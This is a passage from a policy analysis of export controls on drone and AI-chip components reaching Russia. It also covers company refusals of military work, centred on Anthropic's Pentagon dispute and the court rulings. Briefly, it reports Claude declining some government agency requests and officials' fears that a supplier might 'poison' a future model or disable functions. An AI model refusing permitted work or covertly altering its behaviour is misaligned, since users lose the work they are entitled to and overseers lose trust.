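US rules also apply after the first sale, so a Chinese trader who resells the chip to Russia breaks American law. But American inspectors can't search a warehouse in Shenzhen. The US can blacklist the trader, who may then register a new company.

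### Rules on complete drones

Seven countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia but not China. It is an informal understanding that each member carries out through its own export licences. Members have promised to refuse almost every sale of a rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Officials decide case by case on drones that fly that far with a smaller load. Türkiye, a member, has been able to sell its Bayraktar TB2 drone to dozens of countries, partly because the drone carries far less than 500 kilograms.

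The United States has loosened its interpretation of these thresholds. In 2020 it began to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged in the less restricted category. In September 2025 it began to review sales of large military drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft. American manufacturers had complained for years that the old interpretation led customers to buy from China instead. Officials can still refuse a sale, but the changes show that an informal regime does little to restrain a member that wants to export.

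The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members agree on common lists and then license exports separately. The lists include civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, along with many sensors and navigation instruments. China is not a member. Russia is, and because members change the lists by consensus, it can obstruct additions that would hurt its army. Some Western governments have begun to add controls outside the arrangement.

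Both regimes set thresholds that treat a piloted drone and one that chooses its own targets the same if they can fly equally far with the same load. The US Munitions List, which names the military goods that need an American export licence, is more relevant to groups of autonomous machines. It has long covered flight-control systems that let drones swarm, including armed drones that coordinate their targeting. This restricts what American companies sell abroad, but not what they build for the Pentagon.

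The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires governments to consider how the weapons they export will be used. A party may not approve a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons to attack civilians, and it must assess the risk of other serious violations. A government could use these rules to block the sale of a drone that cannot tell a bus from a tank. The treaty has 118 parties, including China, but neither the United States nor Russia has ratified it. It covers parts only when they are exported in a form that lets the buyer assemble a weapon, so it does not apply to a shipment of memory chips.

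China's export rules probably matter most for small drones, because Chinese companies dominate the supply of motors, batteries and cameras. China has required licences for certain drones, engines and radio equipment since 2023. Since September 2024, it has also banned exporters from selling any civilian drone that they know, or should know, is for military use. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, this rule depends on purpose, which a buyer can lie about. If China applied the rule evenly, it would deprive both armies in Ukraine of Chinese drones. President Zelensky complained in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine but still sold them to Russia. The Chinese government denied this.

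### The parts in a Geran-5

None of these rules on complete drones affects one that Russia builds for itself. To hinder that, other governments have to control the parts.

In autumn 2026 a Geran-5 K5-K, a new version of the Russian jet-powered drone, landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*, the drone can carry a 90-kilogram warhead about 1,000 kilometres, and Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components inside. Of the 93, 52 came from American manufacturers, 10 from Chinese and 10 from Swiss, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*.

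When satellite signals fail, the K5-K's Susanin system keeps the drone on course by comparing a camera's view of the ground with stored images. This is navigation rather than target selection, so the K5-K is not clearly an autonomous weapon. But a drone that selected its own targets would need much the same parts.

The K5-K shares its flight electronics with recent versions of the Geran-4, about which more is public. UNITED24 Media's *Unboxing Russia’s Geran-4 Drone* lists memory chips from Micron, transceivers from Maxim or Texas Instruments and relays from a Taiwanese company. Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026) reports that American companies made more than three-quarters of the components in that drone's computer.

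Most of these kinds of parts have been on a Western control list for years. The *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names 50 customs categories of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The United States drew it up with the European Union, Japan and Britain. Tier 1 covers the items of greatest concern, which Russia can't make and few other countries produce. The table matches parts of the K5-K to the nearest category by description.

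| Part | Origin | Place on the priority list |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, memory and other chips | Largely American companies | Tier 1 |
| Modem that links drones in a mesh | Chinese in the Geran-4 | Tier 2 |
| Computer that matches images of the ground | Chinese | Tier 3 |
| Antenna that resists jamming | Russian copy of a foreign model | Tier 3 |
| Jet engine | Assembled in Russia from Chinese parts | None |

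The priority list is only part of the American controls. A later BIS rule added 522 customs categories of industrial goods to those that need a licence for export to Russia or Belarus.

A manufacturer's nationality doesn't show what route a part took. American companies make many of their chips in Asia and sell them through distributors, who may know little about the final buyer. BIS says Russia uses intermediaries and transshipment points to hide the real customer. For example, a distributor might sell a reel of chips to a trader in one country, who sells it to a company in another, which ships it to Russia with a false description. Each sale before the last can look legal. A small batch of chips is also easy to hide, and customs officers would have to find it among the enormous civilian trade in electronics.

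Russia has also replaced some Western parts. The Geran-4 that UNITED24 Media describes contained a British microcomputer, while the K5-K uses a Coke Pi, which KP.UA's *ГУР розкрило особливості нової російської "Герані-5 К5-К* calls the Chinese counterpart of the British Raspberry Pi. The change meant that one less Western product was needed, though price may explain it as well as export controls do.

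Replacing every foreign component would be harder. A Ukrainian intelligence official told Radio Svoboda that Russia cannot build an effective drone without them. Ukraine has an interest in saying so, because it wants stricter controls, but the 52 American parts support the claim. Russia would be unlikely to smuggle them if it had equally good ones at home.

### Evidence from the wreckage

Breaches of export controls are easier to detect than the hidden software of an autonomous drone. Ukraine can find evidence of them in the Russian drones used against it, without inspecting a Russian factory. Ukrainian intelligence publishes this evidence in an online database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,377 foreign components from 214 weapons on 13 November 2026.

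A wreck shows that a part reached Russia, but not which trader sent it or, in many cases, when. Some parts may have been in Russian warehouses since before the controls began. Investigators can use a part's markings to ask the manufacturer who bought that batch, but the trail may end at a company that no longer exists.

The database's publishers therefore ask governments to act earlier in the supply chain by banning re-export to Russia, inspecting deliveries to risky countries more closely and requiring banks to help with the checks. Involving banks seems the most promising of these measures, since it is easier for a trader to relabel a box of chips than to get paid without leaving a record. But the checks would slow much ordinary trade, and countries that profit from reselling have little reason to carry them out.

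Machinery may be easier to control than components, because a machine tool is large, expensive and needs spare parts. The priority list includes computer-controlled lathes and milling machines for this reason. Even so, *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants, 17 of them made outside China. The Chinese machines also contained European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts. Cutting off those parts might slow China's production of machine tools for Russia, but a lathe already installed can keep making missile parts for years.

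### The computer in the V2U

The V2U, a small Russian drone that apparently chooses its own targets, is a better test of whether export controls can stop autonomy. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203. The A203 contains a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and other machines that need to interpret camera images.

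iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the module's price as $249. That may be too low, because Nvidia sells several versions and Ukrainian intelligence named only the family. Most of the rest of the V2U is Chinese, including its propulsion, rangefinder and control electronics. Ukrainian intelligence named one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers of parts, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, though that does not show which company, if any, supplied the computer.

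Nvidia left the Russian market, and American rules forbid anyone to send its Jetson modules to Russia without a licence. But a Chinese company can lawfully buy a Jetson, because the limits on AI chips for China are based on performance and the Jetson falls below them.

The limits are based on a score, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) puts the Jetson Orin at roughly one-fourteenth of an H200's power, which would give it a score of about 1,100. That would be below every limit in the October 2023 rules, where the main threshold was 4,800 and the lowest, for unusually compact chips, was 1,600.

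The module was legal in Shenzhen but illegal in Moscow, and the Chinese government had no duty to enforce the American rule on shipments between the two cities.

Washington could close this gap by controlling exports of the Jetson to every country. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Congress to act after reports that Nvidia computers were powering the drones that killed three civilians on 6 July, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported that officials were considering tighter rules but had not decided which models to cover.

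Such a rule would cause some delay, because engineers who moved to a Chinese module would have to revise and test their software. Their drones might also recognise objects more slowly. But the rule would affect every student, farm-robot maker and warehouse that uses a Jetson, and it would give Chinese chipmakers a ready market. A drone also needs only a module fast enough to recognise a truck before flying past it, even if better ones exist.

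### Large-scale computing

Data centres are a much better target for export controls. Only a handful of companies can design or make the advanced chips inside them, and a smuggler would have to move thousands of chips to supply one data centre.

Gupta and Reddie trace the case for such controls partly to the security scholar Ben Buchanan. He argued that computing power gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage, because advanced chips come from few places and a government can restrict their export. He thought that controlling data would be much less effective.

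In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of high-end chips and related technology, aiming to slow China's military modernisation. Nobody knows how much computing power China would have without the restrictions, so their effect is hard to measure.

These controls also have gaps. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024 and is reportedly under investigation for diverting chips to China, according to a letter from senators on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). A Chinese company can also rent computing power in a third country without importing any chips. *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a temporary rule on 16 November 2026 to limit this kind of access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on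 sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

### Why a drone needs so little

Restrictions on large-scale computing do very little to stop an army from teaching a drone to recognise tanks.

By a rough estimate, a single graphics card can train a small program to find objects in pictures in less than a week. Such a program needs about 30 billion operations to process one image, and about three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 images, each shown 500 times, would take 30 billion × 3 × 100,000 × 500, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A card that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would finish in a little over five days.

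A 2023 US executive order singled out AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training the object-finding program took about one 20-millionth of that. Any limit low enough to cover it would also cover the work of many students and small companies.

Engineers seldom have to write recognition software from scratch, either. Researchers have published good object-recognition programs already trained on ordinary photographs, and a drone maker can download one and train it further on pictures of armoured vehicles. Both the American rules and the Wassenaar lists generally exempt published software. The exemption protects research and free speech, and it is also practical because a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

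Data are harder to get than software. A program trained on clean photographs often fails to recognize a muddy tank under a net in footage from a cheap camera. Armies at war collect large amounts of suitable footage, and a government could put it under export controls as a military good. That would probably slow armed groups and countries without recent combat experience. It would not slow Russia, which has its own footage from the war in Ukraine.

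### Price, volume and delay

In a joint statement, BIS and its counterparts in four allied countries said their export controls had "hindered Russia’s ability to wage its illegal war". This claim is hard to test because nobody knows how many drones Russia would have built without the controls.

The clearest measured effect of the controls is higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised the prices they charged Russia for controlled goods by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers. The Kyiv School of Economics found that the total value of Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods was only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. The quantity probably fell by more, since each dollar bought less.

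Russia can afford even a large increase in the price of a drone's computer. If a $249 module costs 87% more, Russia pays an extra $217. That is less than 1% of the reported price of a Lancet, though it is most of the $300 price of the first Molniya. If all the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025 had carried such a module, the extra cost would have been under half a million dollars. A militia or a poor country would find the increase harder to afford than Russia does.

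Evidence about delay is thinner, but one of the better examples is a Chinese measure. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect a new supplier until the following spring. A delay of about six months is a serious problem in a war where designs change every few weeks. The case also suggests that the country making the cheap parts has at least as much power over drone production as the country designing the chips. A coalition that wanted to slow the growth of machine communities would need to include China, which sells to both sides.

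### The exporters' interests

Export controls cost a government's own companies sales, whether or not the target loses anything, so the companies press for looser rules. Their argument has merit beyond self-interest, because foreign rivals can take those sales and spend the income on better products. If Chinese robot makers switched from Nvidia to a domestic supplier, the United States would lose both the sales and the power to withhold them later.

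American policy on AI chips has shifted with such arguments. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that divided countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Four months later it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200-class chips to approved customers in China. The US government takes a share of the revenue, which gives it a reason to approve sales that is unrelated to security.

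Enforcement of the controls has also been questioned. The senators' letter cites reports that the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed went to the Justice Department and then changed after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, report that the department also faces scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite objections from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

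The scandal then pushed policy toward tighter controls. Besides the November rule on data centres, Congress was considering new chip controls in its annual policy legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. Nvidia widened its own sales restrictions and tracking at the end of the month, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports. This may help, because a manufacturer can trace its products better than a customs officer can, but Nvidia could relax its rules once lawmakers are no longer watching.

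### The argument of *The LLM Mirage*

Gupta and Reddie think these reversals have a deeper cause than lobbying. The "mirage" they describe is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. In their account, officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. Computing power was easy to count, so they used it as a substitute for danger, and then limiting it became the goal. Because nobody had to show which misuse a threshold prevented, the next administration could trade the threshold away without showing that the danger had passed.

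They also argue that the substitute does not cover the weapons that matter. Ukraine's army runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models on Jetson Orins. A Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* is for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Neither requires a restricted data centre. They add that Chinese companies trained strong general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

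Under their alternative, AI becomes a weapon through "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" to cause harm, create an asymmetric advantage in conflict or materially help with either. This definition would cover a small targeting model that worked but not a huge chatbot without a credible route to misuse. Independent evaluators would test AI on specific tasks, such as recognising targets through a damaged sensor or coordinating drones after some are lost. Each test would specify the data, measure of success, conditions and hardware. If a dangerous ability appeared on cheaper hardware, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds.

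Their diagnosis fits the V2U very well. It is less convincing as a criticism of data-centre controls, which may be worth having to guard against other dangers, such as cyberattacks by the most capable models. Gupta and Reddie do not claim that computing power is irrelevant. DeepSeek's success shows that clever engineers can do a lot with permitted chips, but they might have done more with better ones.

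The definition excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets, but includes systems that need only minor changes. Object recognition is hard to classify under this test, since retraining a lorry-detection program to detect tanks may take a few days on one graphics card. A strict reading would class much ordinary computer vision as a weapon, while a loose one would miss the software that drone makers start from.

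Officials would also learn from the tests what is dangerous without gaining a way to control it. Suppose the evaluators found that a $249 module and a free program were enough to hunt vehicles despite jamming. The Commerce Department could lower its threshold to cover the module, which would burden students and robot makers, or leave the threshold where it is. Either way, the department could do nothing about the program. The proposal would be more useful for things that are still scarce, such as battlefield footage or software that coordinates a large group under jamming, if evaluators could identify them before anyone published them.

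## Companies that refuse: Google and Anthropic

Export controls let a government keep technology from a foreign army. A company can try to limit its own government's use of its technology by refusing to sell it or by forbidding certain uses. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its staff protested. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded the company as a security risk.

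Neither refusal kept this kind of technology from the Pentagon, because other companies were willing to supply it. Refusals most often fail this way. They can also fail because the government forces the company to give in, or because people use a product in ways its maker has forbidden. But even a refusal that fails can delay a project and show the public what the military asked for.

### Google and Project Maven

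The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software would mark vehicles, buildings and people in the footage so that analysts could look at those first. Google supplied image-recognition software. Google's contract was reportedly worth no more than $15 million, but leaked emails showed that its managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

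Google said the software only marked images for people to review. Critics inside the company thought that helping an analyst find a truck faster could also speed up an attack on it. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people.

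This pledge, like the ban on biological weapons, depended on a technology's purpose, and it had a similar weakness. The principal purpose of the Maven software was to sort video, so Google could arguably have stayed in the project without breaking the pledge. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, reportedly took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also had contracts. The project grew into a system that combines information from many sources and helps officers choose targets. In 2024 Palantir won a contract for it worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

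Google dropped its pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. By the end of the year, Pentagon staff were using Google's Gemini model on an internal platform called GenAI.mil. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had also agreed to supply models for classified work, with use allowed for "any lawful government purpose".

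Nobody could enforce Google's pledge, and the company could end it without notice by editing a web page. Even so, the pledge lasted more than six years.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accepted both limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

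That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

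A Pentagon spokesman said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in using AI for either purpose. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it in practice. But "all lawful uses" is very broad for autonomous weapons, since neither a treaty nor the Pentagon's own directive bans them, so the contract would have let officials change their minds without asking Anthropic.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's limits came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including their "failure modes". He also said publicly that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence. Better models would remove this objection, so it is much weaker than O'Connell's claim that a machine must never decide to kill. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic had entered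 a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. Under its proposal, Claude would have turned a commander's orders into instructions for the drones, without choosing targets.

A model like Claude is far too large to run on a cheap drone, but it could be useful for directing a group of them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a possible deployment in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike.

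### The ultimatum and the blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said he had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over the department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that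 it is indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

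The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael wanted the limit removed, and his post also makes him one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development, so he would help decide what replaced the limit.

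Anthropic said the government had never before publicly labeled an American company a supply chain risk, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president, who is accountable for how the armed forces fight, and nobody elected Amodei. It also argues that a supplier allowed to forbid one lawful use could later forbid another, perhaps during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a moderate version of this argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works for a think tank close to the administration and filed a brief supporting the government.

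This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. People who welcome a company's refusal to help with autonomous weapons might object if another company refused to help defend an ally.

The government also argues that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, a risk Michael warned of in a four-page memo. He cited a comment by an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the comment to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. An officer under fire can't wait for that call.

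Anthropic answers that it never tried to approve individual operations. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In the company's view, a maker knows better than a customer what its product can't do safely, and may say so in the contract. Other suppliers routinely do this without claiming control over their customers' operations, as when a manufacturer rates a crane for ten tonnes.

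The crane comparison works well for reliability but less well for surveillance, where Anthropic also argued that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. That is a political judgement, which Congress would normally make. But Congress has made few such judgements about autonomous weapons, which weakens the government's democratic argument. In practice, "lawful" largely means permitted by the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite.

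Both sides agree that the Pentagon may buy its AI from another company. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could also punish the company that refused.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The laws look similar, but their differences mattered a great deal.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | A 2018 law on government purchases of information technology |
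| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the 2010 law did not let Hegseth order contractors to stop unrelated business with a supplier. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

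Much of her ruling concerns what Anthropic can do to a model after delivery. The government did not rebut evidence that the company can do nothing. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. To change it, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before accepting. By the summer the government had stopped relying on the danger that Anthropic would interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

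The label remained because the other designation was still in force. In early September Michael posted that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

Three weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had already stopped some government users from getting work done. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the risk therefore depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

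The judges were unimpressed by the evidence that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model. They reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions, since it can't use AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each one. This is a fair point, because a newly trained model is in effect a new product, and tests may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But it applies equally to every other company that supplies such models.

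The majority's best-known example of a refusal is also weaker than it sounds. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious acts, and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, which does not include openly enforcing a contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that the majority treats a contractor as a certain danger once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

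The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply-chain risk", because the laws define it differently. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had kept giving Anthropic work even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that it acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years and that nobody called them a security risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

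The Pentagon seems to have stopped buying Claude because Anthropic refused the contract term. That refusal does little to explain why Hegseth also tried to forbid, say, an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department. That order did nothing to protect military systems, and it is the strongest sign that he wanted to make an example of the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had overturned rulings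 for the executive. A victory would make it easier for the next company to refuse, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to accept any company's limits.

### What the rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns and published part of the contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

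The clause on weapons forbids only what some other rule already forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later revision of the Pentagon's directive would not weaken the contract. But the directive then in force required only "appropriate" human judgment. The Pentagon could probably use the model in an autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews, or had been exempted from them by a waiver, without breaking the contract.

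OpenAI's practical measures may do more. It supplies its models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety software, and some of its staff with security clearances follow the work. A drone whose communications are jammed can't use a model that runs in a data centre. But a cloud model could still plan a whole group's attacks before launch, or direct drones whose links still work.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. His criticism of the contract's wording is largely right, though he ignores the value of supplying models only through the cloud.

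Google's classified agreement reportedly states that the company's AI is "not intended for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". This wording is weaker than a prohibition, and "appropriate" is again undefined. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems without announcing any comparable exception.

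Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, OpenAI is at least as exposed to exclusion as Anthropic. A company that runs its own safety software on its own servers can deny the Pentagon a function at any time, which Anthropic could not do with a delivered model. The law allows the defence secretary to exclude such a supplier but doesn't require him to, so the protection lasts as long as he accepts it.

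### DJI's drones in Ukraine

DJI, a Chinese company, dominates the world market for small civilian drones, and soldiers on both sides in Ukraine used its Mavic model from the start of the invasion. In March 2022 Ukraine asked the company to stop Russian forces from using its products. DJI offered to block flights over Ukraine through its software, but this would have grounded Ukrainian drones too. On 26 April 2022 it suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted no one to use its drones to cause harm.

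The drones kept arriving, and both armies were still flying Mavics more than three years later. Shops in other countries continued to sell them, and volunteers and traders carried them across the border. A company that sells through thousands of retailers can't tell a wedding photographer from someone buying for an infantry battalion. Technicians also replaced or modified the drones' software to remove DJI's restrictions.

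DJI lost control of a physical product, which eventually wears out or gets shot down. Losing control of software is worse because it does neither. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets anyone download its Llama models, and its licence used to forbid military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one for military purposes anyway. Meta had no way to take back the copy they had downloaded.

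Anthropic kept Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the model, private, but it limited the Pentagon's use of Claude only by contract. It could not have detected a breach. If an officer had connected Claude to a group of armed drones, the company would have learned about it from a leak or a newspaper. According to the *Washington Post*, Palantir's Maven system used Claude to help select targets in the war with Iran while the government was expelling Anthropic. That did not necessarily break the contract, because people still approved the strikes, but Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon's account of who approved what.

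### When a refusal has force

Companies that refuse are so often replaced because refusal blocks a job only if every supplier refuses. If five companies could do a job and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. With ten companies, it falls to about one in nine. Hegseth needed only one willing supplier and soon had several.

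Refusal is more likely to work when few companies can make the product. Only a few make the most capable general models, so they could in principle refuse together, though agreeing not to sell might cause them trouble under competition law. Hundreds of firms can write software that recognises a truck, and no coalition could include them all. Corporate refusal is therefore least effective against the small attack drones already flying in Ukraine. It could be more effective against software for planning and coordinating very large groups, if that turns out to need the best models.

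A government can coerce even a unique supplier. The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and it is unclear whether a court would let the government order a company to retrain a model against the company's judgement. Instead, the exclusion put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it about their concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the drug regulator. An injunction in March prevented much of the damage, but a smaller company might not have survived until the hearing.

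American companies can at least sue their government. A Chinese or Russian firm that refused to supply its army would have far less protection, so restraint by American companies alone would not stop Chinese and Russian firms from supplying theirs.

### What the refusals achieved

When Google withdrew from Maven, the Pentagon lost one of the world's best image-recognition teams, at least for a while. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The Pentagon seems to have taken the protests seriously. It asked an advisory board to draft ethical principles for military AI and adopted a set in 2020. These include the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but Maven's critics had wanted much more.

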